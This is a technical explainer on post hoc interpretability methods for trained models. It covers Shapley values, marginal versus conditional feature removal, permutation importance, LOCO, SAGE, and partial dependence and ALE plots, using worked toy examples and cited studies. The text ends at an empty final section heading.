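# Explaining a Trained Model: Dataset-Level and Prediction-Level Explanations by Features, Interactions, Training Points and Nearest Neighbours

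## What post hoc explanations explain

A post hoc explanation describes what a machine-learning model has learned. It is produced after training, without changing the model. Hospitals use such models to score patients for risk, and banks use them to score loan applications. Developers can usually measure how often a model is right, but it is harder to tell why it gave a particular patient a high score, because the answer may lie in millions of internal numbers that mean nothing to a reader. Post hoc methods try to explain either the model's behaviour over a whole dataset or a single prediction, by pointing to inputs, combinations of inputs, or particular training examples.

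### Models, training and two small examples

A model, for this purpose, is a function that takes numbers in and gives a number out. The inputs are its features (a patient's age, say, or blood pressure) and the output is its prediction. Here is one that fits on a single line, under the name Model A:

f(x1, x2, x3) = x1 + 2·x2·x3

Each feature is +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of the other two. That makes eight equally likely inputs, with these outputs:

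| | x2 = +1, x3 = +1 | x2 = −1, x3 = −1 | x2 = +1, x3 = −1 | x2 = −1, x3 = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x1 = +1** | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| **x1 = −1** | 1 | 1 | −3 | −3 |

Model A's formula is given, but models in practical use get theirs from training, which starts with a set of training points. Each training point pairs some feature values with the correct answer, called the label. Google's beginners' course gives the future price of wheat and the kind of animal in a picture as examples of labels. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes the loss for a point as the gap between the prediction and the label, and many methods square this gap so that large misses count for more. Training means adjusting the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the total loss is small.

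Fit B is about the smallest case of this. It has three training points, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), where the first number is the single feature x and the second is the label y. The model is a straight line through the origin, so its prediction is w·x, and its only parameter is the slope w. The total squared loss is

L(w) = (1 − w)² + (2 − 2w)² + (6 − 3w)²

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as a parameter changes. With many parameters, it is a list of these rates, one for each parameter. For Fit B, the gradient is 28w − 46. When w is small, the gradient is negative, so a steeper line would fit better. The gradient reaches zero at w = 23/14, or about 1.64, which is the slope of Fit B. A neural network rarely allows such a direct solution, so training moves its parameters a little at a time against the gradient, over many batches of examples. A prediction also has a gradient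 with respect to a feature, which is how fast the output changes as that feature changes while the parameters stay fixed.

### Explaining a finished model, or building one that people can read

An alternative to explaining a complicated model is to build a simple one, which Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning*, call model-based interpretability. The paper's preprint, *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019), reproduces an example that other researchers had fitted to the records of 12,586 people. It predicts stroke risk for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and consists of seven if-then statements. If the patient has paralysis on one side of the body and is over 60, the risk of a stroke within a year is 58.9%. Otherwise the model checks the next condition, and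 a patient who meets none of the conditions gets a default risk of 8.7%. A nurse could apply the model without a computer, and it needs no post hoc explanation.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should build interpretable models for decisions in medicine or criminal justice, and that explaining opaque ones tends to prolong bad practice. Murdoch and colleagues largely agree, preferring an interpretable model where it predicts well enough and tells its audience what they need. They defend post hoc methods for data such as images, where a single pixel means nothing on its own and simple models often predict worse. Often the model also already exists, and *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) defines post hoc work as analysis applied to an existing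 model.

Some of these methods need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they work on any model. Others use the internal workings of one kind of model, such as a neural network. The textbook chapter *Methods Overview* calls the first group model-agnostic and the second model-specific.

### Three standards, two of them still open

Murdoch and colleagues judge an interpretation by three standards. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the relationships in the data. Descriptive accuracy, which other writers call faithfulness, is the degree to which an interpretation method objectively captures the relationships the model has learned. Relevancy is whether the result gives a particular audience insight into the problem they have chosen. The first two standards cover errors made in fitting the model to the data and errors made in explaining the fitted model.

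Someone who is still choosing a model may have to give up some predictive accuracy for a rule list that everyone can follow. A post hoc method is applied after training and leaves the parameters alone, so it can't change the model's predictions or their accuracy. Only descriptive accuracy and relevancy can still be improved. Predictive accuracy still matters, since a faithful explanation of a bad model describes its mistakes. Predictive accuracy also needs to be measured on the people the model will be used for, because a model that does well on one hospital's patients may do badly on another's.

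Descriptive accuracy is the harder of the remaining two to measure. Nobody knows the correct explanation of a large network, and Murdoch and colleagues complain that researchers often fall back on a few hand-picked explanations that look reasonable. A partial remedy is to generate data from a known process, train a model on it until its predictions are nearly perfect, and check whether the explanation recovers the process. Model A allows a better check, because anyone can compare an explanation of it with its formula. Relevancy depends on the audience. In genomics, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different account of the same model, and all four accounts can be consistent.

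*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) keeps the three 2019 standards as the lowest of five tiers of evidence, and widens the first standard to cover worst-case errors and accuracy within subgroups. Yu is also an author of the 2019 paper. The higher tiers require review by independent experts, stable results under small changes, success on new datasets and, at the top, a prediction that a new experiment confirms.

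### Two levels and six questions

Murdoch and colleagues divide post hoc methods by how much of the model's behaviour they cover. Dataset-level interpretation, which many authors call global, deals with the general relationships a model has learned. Prediction-level interpretation, or local, deals with why the model gave one output for one input. Crossing the levels with the things an explanation can point to gives six questions:

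| | Features | Interactions between features | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dataset level** | Which inputs does the model rely on most? | Which inputs matter to the model mainly in combination? | Which records best represent what the model learned from? |
| **Prediction level** | Which facts about this patient raised or lowered the score? | Which facts changed this score only because they occurred together? | Which records led the model to this output? |

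The top row suits people making decisions about the model as a whole. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Dataset-level Exploration* describes a model for heart-attack risk, where learning that some medical measurements have no influence on the predictions would let its builders drop them. The bottom row suits a person affected by a single prediction. Murdoch and colleagues describe a report on "Mr. Z", whom a model had marked as likely to be arrested; race had the tallest bar in the chart of his features. For interactions, they cite a study of fruit-fly embryos in which researchers looked for genes that repeatedly appeared together along the decision paths of a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) and identified gene–gene interactions with 80% accuracy.

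Explanations based on training examples fit less neatly into the division between dataset-level and prediction-level explanations. Murdoch and colleagues list influential data points and nearest neighbours (the training examples most similar to the case being predicted) as prediction-level alternatives to feature scores. But they also present influence functions, which estimate how much one training point affected a prediction, as a dataset-level way to find mislabelled records.

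A feature can matter a great deal for one person and hardly at all for the next, because its effect depends on the other features. A single dataset-wide score hides this variation. Explanations of individual predictions can show it, but nobody can read enough of them to be sure of the general pattern.

People ask more than these six questions. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) collected 112, and found that most work in the field addresses the model's output and neglects the data and the analysis around it. They describe engineers giving decision-makers a ranked list of influential variables. The decision-makers then want to know whether they can trust the data sources and what would happen under some feasible intervention, and the list answers neither question.

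### The model or the world

That question about interventions is about the world, but readers can easily mistake an explanation of a model for an answer to it. The preprint by Murdoch and colleagues describes a well-known case in which researchers fitted a model to data from 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die within 60 days. The model learned that asthma goes with a lower risk of death. This was true in the data because patients with asthma had received aggressive care, which had worked. But asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and a hospital that used the model to set priorities would have pushed asthma patients down the queue. The researchers caught the problem because they could read the model's parts directly. Any correct description of a model, post hoc or not, can mislead a reader who takes it for a description of the disease.

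Which method is better can depend on whether the user wants to explain the model or the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of scoring features that differ in how they fill in the features they leave out. The first gives credit only to features the model uses, while the second spreads credit over correlated features, whether the model uses them or not. A rejected loan applicant needs an explanation of the bank's model, and the first method worked better for this. When simulated applicants reset their top-ranked features to the average, their predicted risk of default fell much faster under the first method's ranking. The second test simulated a leukaemia drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000. Here the second method recovered more of the 40, because a model may use one gene from a correlated group and ignore the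 one that affects the response.

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that the gap remains however much models and explanations improve. People test a model by comparing its predictions with outcomes, and an explanation by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison includes the mechanism that produced the outcomes, so even perfect results on both leave open whether the model works the way the world does. Oh and Jin still allow explanations a role in science as a source of hypotheses, provided that support for those hypotheses comes from elsewhere, such as established theory or an experiment on the phenomenon itself. Chen and colleagues could score the leukaemia test only because they had planted the 40 genes themselves, which fits this argument rather well.

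### The output or the error

People confuse explaining a prediction with explaining its error at least as often as they confuse the first pair. At x = 3, Fit B gives about 4.93, and the label is 6. Someone might ask why the output is 4.93, or why it misses by about 1.07. The second question needs the label, so nobody can ask it about a new patient whose outcome is unknown. The answers can also differ, because a feature may change predictions a lot without making them more accurate.

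*Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares 26 methods that withhold features from a model and measure what changes. Many measure the change in the prediction for one input. Some measure the change in the loss on that prediction, and others the change in the average loss over the dataset. Shapley Effects, a dataset-level method, ignores the labels and measures how far the output moves from the full model's output. The choice between explaining output and explaining error is therefore separate from the choice between the dataset level and the prediction level. SAGE, for instance, is a dataset-level method that explains error. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes SAGE's scores as each feature's share of the model's predictive performance.

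*Rule of Thumb* (2026) sorts methods similarly, by level and by whether they score a feature on how much it changes the output or on how much it helps to predict. It presents its own method as the first that works on single predictions and scores features by how well they predict. This claim is hard to reconcile with the 2020 survey, in which Covert and colleagues had already listed two methods, LossSHAP and CXPlain, that use the label to measure whether a feature makes an individual prediction more or less correct.

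The practical value of explaining a model's error is clearest once the model is in service. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) used hospital records of 147,000 procedures. They trained a model on the first year of data to predict how long a procedure would last, then ran it on the next three years as if the hospital had deployed it. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap was not apparent in the model's overall loss, but when they divided the loss among the features, room 6's share changed visibly at that point. The same plots also revealed two real problems. A temporary fault in the hospital's electronic records had affected the general anaesthesia feature. The atrial fibrillation feature lowered the loss at first but later raised it, because new technology and staffing changed how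 long the procedure for that condition took. Explaining only the model's outputs could have shown that the model was using this feature, but not that the feature had begun to increase the model's error.

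## Removing a feature from a trained model

People often judge how much something contributed by imagining the same case without it. If a model gives a patient a high risk score, but would have given her an average one without her blood pressure as an input, then her blood pressure seems to explain the high score. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue in *Explaining by Removing* that methods which withhold features from a model apply this reasoning, which the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill called the method of difference.

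Removing a feature is difficult because most trained models need every input. Model A computes x1 + 2·x2·x3, so it can't produce an output if x3 is blank. Putting in a zero doesn't make the feature unknown, because the model treats a blood pressure of zero as a real reading. Blurring part of an image can fail too, because a large object such as a mountain is still recognizable when blurred. Some researchers instead train a separate model for every set of features. With d features that means 2^d models, and the smaller ones are different models from the one that needs explaining. Researchers can use them to find out how well someone could predict without blood pressure, but not how the existing model uses it.

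### The restricted model

Most methods keep the trained model f and substitute other values for the removed features. Let S be the set of features that count as known. The restricted model F_S(x) is the average output of f when the features in S keep their values from the input x and the other features take substitute values. If every feature is known, F_S is just f. If none is known, F_S is a constant, the baseline from which known features move the output. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, distinguish three versions of F_S by where the substitute values come from. Below, E means an average over the data, capital X is a randomly chosen record, and "rest" means the features outside S.

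- **Fixed baseline:** F_S(x) = f(x_S, b_rest). The user picks one reference input b, such as an average patient or a grey image, and copies the missing values from it.
- **Marginal filling-in:** F_S(x) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. The missing values come from randomly chosen records, whatever the known values are.
- **Conditional filling-in:** F_S(x) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The missing values come only from records that match the known ones.

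Suppose we remove a six-year-old patient's weight from the model's input but keep her age. Marginal filling-in will sometimes give her the weight of a large adult, while conditional filling-in uses the weights of six-year-olds.

The features in Model A are independent, so marginal and conditional filling-in give the same result. At the input (1, 1, 1) with x3 unknown, both average the outputs 3 and −1 to get 1. A baseline of 0 for x3, its mean, also gives 1, but a baseline of −1 gives −1. Fumagalli and colleagues prove more generally that marginal and conditional filling-in agree whenever the features are independent, and that for a linear model marginal filling-in is the same as using the mean as the baseline. The serious disagreements therefore come from correlated features, which are common in real datasets.

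### The Shapley value

The restricted model gives one number for every set of known features, which is far too many to show anybody. A feature's contribution also depends on what is already known, since a second measurement of the same thing adds little to the first. The usual solution comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its players. Here the players are features, and v(S) is whatever the set S achieves, for instance the restricted model's output F_S(x). The Shapley value of feature i is

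φ_i = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what i adds when it joins S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. So the Shapley value is the average amount a feature adds when the features become known one at a time, over every order in which that can happen.

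*Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives a toy case, the model f = x1·x2 at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), the game's value v is 1 when both features are known and 0 otherwise. In either order, the first feature adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each feature averages 1/2. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead, the model and the prediction stay the same, but x1 never adds anything because its known value equals its baseline value, and x2 gets the whole 1. Likewise, a patient whose age equals the baseline age will get a score of zero for age, however heavily the model relies on it.

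Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms for every game:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to v(all features) − v(no features).
- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every set containing neither of them get equal scores.
- **Dummy:** a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if one game is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those two.

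The proof of uniqueness starts with all-or-nothing games, which have value 1 if every member of some group T is present and 0 otherwise. Features outside T get a score of zero by the dummy axiom, and those inside T share the 1 equally by symmetry and efficiency. Every game whose value is 0 when no features are present is a weighted sum of all-or-nothing games, so additivity (which here covers multiplying a game by a constant) fixes the scores for all of them.

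The uniqueness theorem does not determine which game v to use. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that people cite it to justify scores that differ widely because each method builds v differently. Users want the axioms to hold for the model f, but they hold for v instead. A feature that does not appear in the formula for f may still add something to v.

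### A feature and its exact copy

That happens in about the smallest example possible. Let f = x1, and let x2 be an exact copy of x1 in every record, with a mean of zero. A version of this example appears in Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. For a record where both features equal 1, the restricted model gives:

| Known features | Marginal filling-in | Conditional filling-in |
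|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of x1** | **1** | **1/2** |
| **Shapley value of x2** | **0** | **1/2** |

The two columns differ only in the row where x2 alone is known. Marginal filling-in draws x1 at random regardless of x2, so the output averages zero. Conditional filling-in uses the value of x1 implied by x2, so whichever feature is added first gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature half. A fixed baseline of zero gives the same scores as marginal filling-in.

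### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues think the conditional answer is wrong, since x2 has no effect on f. Their causal argument is that a program's inputs cause its output, so to measure the effect of some inputs, one sets them by hand and lets the others vary as they normally would. Because setting x2 by hand does not change x1, one averages over the untouched inputs without conditioning on the ones set by hand, which is marginal filling-in.

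They also ran experiments on linear models, using both simulated data and smartphone motion data, and found that marginal scores were closer to the true contributions than conditional scores were. This is weaker evidence for marginal scores than it seems, because they defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which for a linear model is the marginal Shapley value. Anyone who prefers conditional scores would reject that definition.

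The case for conditional filling-in starts from impossible records, such as the six-year-old with an adult's weight. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) credits Aas and colleagues with arguing that marginal scores can explain a prediction incorrectly when features are highly correlated. Chen and colleagues report a related objection from Frye and colleagues, that marginal filling-in evaluates the model on impossible data points. This does no harm when f = x1. But on the same data, where x2 always equals x1, the model 11·x1 − 10·x2 gives the same output as f on every record that can occur. At (1, 1) its marginal scores are 11 and −10, while its conditional scores are still 1/2 and 1/2.

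Janzing and colleagues reply by distinguishing a person's true features from the numbers fed into the program. A program can receive an age of 6 and a weight of 90 kilograms even though no child of six weighs that much, and what it would then output is a fact about the program. This shows that the marginal question makes sense, but whether someone needs the answer depends on their situation. An engineer who worries that one of two duplicate sensors might fail would want to know about the 11 and the −10. A doctor whose patients always have matching values would learn about behaviour that she will never see, in a region where the training data did nothing to make the model's output sensible.

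Covert and colleagues favour conditional filling-in for a different reason, arguing that it is the only kind consistent with the standard axioms of probability. On this view, F_S(x) is a best guess at the model's output by someone who knows only the features in S, and who would use what those features reveal about the others.

Chen and colleagues, two of whom also wrote that paper, recommend marginal filling-in for being "true to the model" and conditional filling-in for being "true to the data", based on the loan and leukaemia experiments described earlier. They also used survey records of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, but not body mass index. Body mass index got a marginal score of zero. Conditional scoring gave it some of the importance that had belonged to the four features the model used.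 Conditional scores therefore depend on which features the analyst includes in the explanation, even features the model doesn't use.

Chen and colleagues find this useful because, if a lender has removed a sensitive feature such as race, a conditional score could reveal that the model is reconstructing it from other features. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that the same behaviour could lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that the model is sensitive to a feature it ignores. Both are right about what the score does. The auditor's mistake is to assume that the model uses a feature because the feature carries information about the output. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) suggests a weaker dummy axiom, which guarantees a zero score only if neither the model nor the data distribution depends on the feature. The data distribution does depend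 on the copied feature, so its half share does not violate that axiom.

In practice, the harder problem with conditional filling-in is estimating it. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients, and the model used three of the ten features. Conditional scores also credited the other seven. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features got identical scores. With noise, no two patients share an exact value for any feature, so knowing one feature is enough to identify the record, and the first feature in every order gets all the credit. Counting nearby values as matches helps, but nobody knows how close the values should have to be. Chen and colleagues needed six hours to estimate the conditional quantities for their 1,000 genes. They got similar results in seconds by training a different linear model that spreads its weights over correlated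 genes, then scoring that model with marginal filling-in.

This may explain why the literature disagrees about which version is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) says that the most common software uses the marginal one. Both descriptions fit SHAP, the best-known of these packages. Its inventors defined the scores conditionally but approximated them by marginal filling-in, which was easier to compute. Error bars for conditional scores are also recent. Earlier work concentrated almost entirely on point estimates, but *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) provides confidence intervals for a dataset-level version.

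The choice between marginal and conditional scores may matter less to the people reading them than the dispute suggests. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of Shapley explanation on 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, over 3,735 case reviews. None of the eight reliably made decisions more accurate than showing no explanation. Conditional explanations multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 1.6, which is undesirable in fraud review if accuracy doesn't also improve. Marginal explanations had no clear effect on confidence. However, the study used a fast approximation that found the correct top feature 80% of the time for marginal scores but only 63% of the time for conditional ones, so reviewers may have been judging rather poor estimates of the conditional scores.

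### One restricted model, three games

So far v(S) has been the output for a single input. Fumagalli and colleagues show that the same restricted model also yields two games about the whole dataset:

| Game | Value of a set S | Level | What the Shapley values add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | F_S(x) for one input x | Prediction | The output for x, minus the starting point |
| Variance | The variance of F_S(X) over the data | Dataset | The variance of the model's outputs |
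| Loss | Minus the average loss of F_S(X) against the labels | Dataset | How much the full model reduces the loss, compared with always predicting the starting point |

All three use the same formula to divide a quantity among the features, and the same choice of how to fill in a removed feature's value. Dataset-level and prediction-level explanations differ in which quantity is divided.

In the copied-feature example, x1 can get very different scores in the three games. Let x1 be +1 or −1 with equal chance, and use marginal filling-in, so that x2 scores zero in all three. In the prediction game, x1 scores 1 on some records and −1 on the others. In the variance game it scores 1, the entire variance of the output. Its score in the loss game depends on the labels. Under squared loss, x1 scores 1 if the label always equals x1, because the model's predictions are then perfect. It scores −1 if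 the label is always 0, because the predictions would then be better without x1. The variance score is the same in both cases because the variance game doesn't use labels.

Within any of the games, the Shapley value is one of several ways to summarize a feature's effect. Fumagalli and colleagues define a feature's pure effect as what it adds when nothing else is known, and its full effect as what the model loses when only that feature is missing. The Shapley value averages the feature's contribution over these two cases and all those in between. They compared the three summaries by simulating four features and a model that used only three of them and included some interaction terms (parts of the output that depend on features jointly). When the correlation between features was 0.9, conditional filling-in gave all four features similarly large pure effects, including the one the model did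 not use. The full effects were small because the other features could substitute for whichever one was missing. Likewise, in the exact-copy example, x1 and x2 each have a pure effect of 1 and a full effect of 0 under conditional filling-in, with the Shapley value halfway between.

The summaries also differ greatly in how much computation they need. A pure or full effect requires two values of the game. An exact Shapley value requires all 2^d, more than a million for 20 features, and with marginal or conditional filling-in each value is an average over many runs of the model. For larger models, people usually estimate the Shapley value from a random sample of orders, or use a shortcut that works for one type of model, such as decision trees.

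## Feature importance across a dataset

A lender may want to know which features its model relies on in general, rather than why it turned down one applicant. This requires one score per feature for the whole dataset. Several such scores are in common use, and they can rank the features of the same model differently. The rankings usually differ because the scores measure different things, but some scores also give misleading results when features are correlated.

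### Permutation importance

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, though it works on any model. It scrambles one feature and measures how much worse the model predicts:

1. Measure the model's average loss on a set of labelled records.
2. Shuffle one feature's values among the records and leave everything else in place.
3. Run the same model on the shuffled records and measure the average loss again.
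4. Subtract the original loss from the new one, and average the result over several shuffles.

In symbols, with L for the loss and x_j′ for feature j's value in a randomly chosen record, the score is

PI_j = E[L(y, f(x_j′, x_rest))] − E[L(y, f(x))]

Suppose the labels equal Model A's outputs, x1 + 2·x2·x3, so its loss is zero. Shuffling x1 leaves its value unchanged half the time and otherwise changes the output by 2, so the average squared error is half of 2², or 2. Shuffling x2 or x3 changes the output by 4 half the time, so each has a score of half of 4², or 8.

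Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the new loss by the original one instead of subtracting. A ratio of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means scrambling it doubles the loss. Model A has no such ratio because its original loss is zero. Both versions should use records the model did not train on. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, cite a demonstration that features of pure noise can look important on training data.

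### Other scores for the same model

Conditional permutation importance follows the same steps but takes the replacement value only from records that match on the other features. Model A's features are independent, so its scores stay at 2, 8 and 8.

To compute leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO ("covariate" is another word for feature), the analyst trains a new model by the same method without the feature, then subtracts the original model's loss from the new model's. Without x1, the best possible model is 2·x2·x3, which has a loss of 1. Without x2, x3 is useless and the best model is x1 alone, with a loss of 4. The LOCO scores are 1, 4 and 4, half the permutation scores. A retrained model predicts the average over the missing feature, whereas the original model still uses the shuffled values, which doubles the squared error. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy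 Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, prove that for any perfect predictor under squared error, permutation importance is twice the total index. With independent features, the total index is the variance that remains, on average, when every other feature is fixed. LOCO under squared error equals the total index, as *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) points out.

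The LOCO scores add up to 9, but the variance of Model A's output is only 5. x1 contributes 1 of that variance, and the product of x2 and x3 contributes the other 4, which LOCO counts once for x2 and again for x3. The Shapley value of the variance game avoids this double counting by averaging what each feature adds over all the orders in which the features can become known. x1 always adds 1. x2 adds 4 if x3 is already known and 0 otherwise. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so x2 gets 2, and by symmetry so does x3. These scores of 1, 2 and 2 are called Shapley effects. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) divides them by the total variance, which here gives shares of 20%, 40% and 40%.

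SAGE (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) applies the Shapley value to the loss game. To estimate the values, it starts with no features known, adds them in a random order, records how far the average loss falls at each step, and averages each feature's results over many orders. For Model A the values are again 1, 2 and 2, because the labels equal the outputs.

| Measure | Question it answers | x1 | x2 | x3 |
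|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | How much worse does this model predict with the feature scrambled? | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Conditional permutation | How much worse, if the scrambled values still fit the other features? | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| LOCO | How much worse would a new model predict without the feature? | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Shapley effects | What is the feature's share of the variance? | 1 | 2 | 2 |
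| SAGE | What is the feature's share of the reduction in loss? | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Partial dependence plot | How does the average prediction change with the feature? | rising line | flat | flat |

Many newer measures are variations on these. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) names LOCO, conditional permutation and the Shapley value as the building blocks of much of the literature.

### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

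A score shows how much a feature matters but not whether the prediction rises or falls with it. To see the direction, analysts often draw a partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001. Its height at a value v is the model's average prediction when the feature is set to v in every record. In Model A, setting x1 to v gives an average of v, so the plot is a straight line. Setting x2 to v gives an average of zero whatever v is, because half of the records have x3 = +1 and the other half have x3 = −1. The plots for x2 and x3 are therefore flat, though each feature matters more than x1 by every score in the table, so a flat plot doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature. An individual conditional expectation plot draws a separate line for each record instead of averaging them. For x2, half of these lines rise and half fall.

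Partial dependence fills in the other features marginally, so it can average over impossible records. Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots, from Apley and Zhu, make smaller changes. The analyst cuts the feature's range into intervals. For the records in each interval, the analyst moves the feature from the interval's lower end to its upper end, leaves their other features alone, and averages the change in the prediction. Adding up these averages from left to right gives the curve. For a smooth model with very narrow intervals, this is

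ALE_j(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x_j | x_j = t] dt

with the integral running from the bottom of the feature's range up to x. For Model A the ALE plots have the same shapes as the partial dependence plots.

When features are correlated, partial dependence and ALE plots can have very different shapes. Suppose the model is f = x1·x2, and x2 is an exact copy of x1 with a mean of zero. On every real record the output is x1². The partial dependence plot for x1 is flat, because it pairs each value of x1 with all the values of x2, which average zero. The ALE curve for x1 has the shape of x1²/2, which is half of the output, and the ALE curve for x2 accounts for the other half.

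ALE works less well as a source of importance scores. Borgonovo and colleagues built two scores from ALE's small steps and tested them on simulated data where the correct values were known. One was far from those values and ranked the features in the wrong order. The other gave two correlated features the same importance as uncorrelated ones.

### Permuting correlated features

Like marginal filling-in, permutation importance creates impossible records. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of pregnant men.

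Hooker and Mentch used simulated data to test how correlated features affect importance rankings. The label was a linear function of ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, plus a little noise. The first five features had a coefficient of 1, and the others had 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They trained random forests, neural networks and linear models on 2,000 records at a time and averaged the results over repeated simulations. When all the features were independent, the three kinds of model ranked them alike and in the correct order. When the correlation between the first two features, x1 and x2, was set to 0.9, the forests and networks ranked both above the three other features with the same coefficient, and often above the one with a coefficient of 1.2. The linear models kept the correct order.

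A smaller experiment showed why. The label depended only on x1, but x2 had a correlation of 0.9 with x1. Real records therefore lay along a diagonal, with both values low or both high. Shuffling x2 produced records far from that diagonal. A decision tree has no data there and gives these records the prediction for one end of the diagonal or the other, so its prediction could change a great deal when only x2 had changed. The problem with neural networks was that those trained on different samples disagreed widely away from the data.

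Permutation importance can also mislead for linear models, even though they extrapolate predictably. Ewald and colleagues simulated 10,000 records in which x2 was almost a copy of x1 and neither was related to the label. A linear model with interaction terms explained more than 99% of the variance in test data, but it included the term 0.36·x1 − 0.36·x2, which is close to zero on every unshuffled record. Shuffling either feature stops the two parts from cancelling, so permutation importance rated both features as relevant.

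Shuffling a feature can give it a higher importance score than the data could justify. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with interactions to 506 records of Boston house values, whose variance is about 84. Shuffling one zoning feature raised the squared error by about 220, so the model did much worse than always guessing the average price. When they allowed only plausible replacement values, the score fell to about 0.72. A random forest on the same data was much less affected, so the amount of inflation depends heavily on the model.

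### Remedies and their cost

*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) had addressed the problem a decade earlier by restricting the shuffling. Its method uses each tree's split points to divide the records into cells, then shuffles a feature's values only within each cell. The paper tested this on twelve features. The first four were correlated at 0.9 and had coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0, while the next four were independent and had coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and 0. Over 500 repetitions, ordinary permutation greatly overrated the correlated group. Shuffling within cells gave the correlated features with a coefficient of 5 almost the same importance as the independent features with a coefficient of −5, but it still overrated the correlated features with coefficients of 2 and 0.

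In real data, using conditional permutation can affect which features a scientist studies next. Strobl and colleagues predicted whether 310 short protein fragments would bind to a target, using 104 chemical properties. With this method, a measure of polarity rose from 11th to 7th in importance, overtaking two properties that were correlated with influential features.

Borgonovo and colleagues use a newer version of the same idea. They transform each feature to follow a normal distribution, predict it from the other features, and shuffle only the prediction errors before converting back. On the ten-feature test above, the correct conditional score for x1 is 0.167 when the features are independent and 0.033 when x1 and x2 are correlated at 0.9. With their method, the scores for linear models and neural networks were close to these values, while those for random forests varied more.

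Conditioning causes the fall from 0.167 to 0.033. The coefficient of x1 is the same in both cases, but x1 adds little once x2 is known. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) notes that LOCO likewise gives two exact copies of a feature scores of zero, even when they are highly predictive. Dropping every feature with a score of zero would therefore remove both copies and the information they share. Hooker and Mentch suggest removing correlated features in pairs and retraining, which measures each pair's joint importance.

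It also follows that matching the coefficients is a poor test of conditional scores. Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, found that in some settings independent features received higher conditional scores than correlated ones of equal strength, and treated this as a flaw. But under squared error, a fully conditional score for a linear model is proportional to the squared coefficient times the part of the feature's variance that the other features don't explain. In the twelve-feature design of Strobl and colleagues, the correct score for x1 is therefore only about 13% of the score for an independent feature with a coefficient of the same size. They reported nearly equal scores as a success, but the near-equality suggests that their cells gave only partial conditioning.

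Strobl's later work treats this as a matter of degree. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, add a threshold that lets the user move the score towards conditional or ordinary permutation importance. *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases in the literature* similarly calls a high score for a feature that is merely correlated with an influential one "not outright wrong", since people mean different things by importance.

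### Choosing a measure

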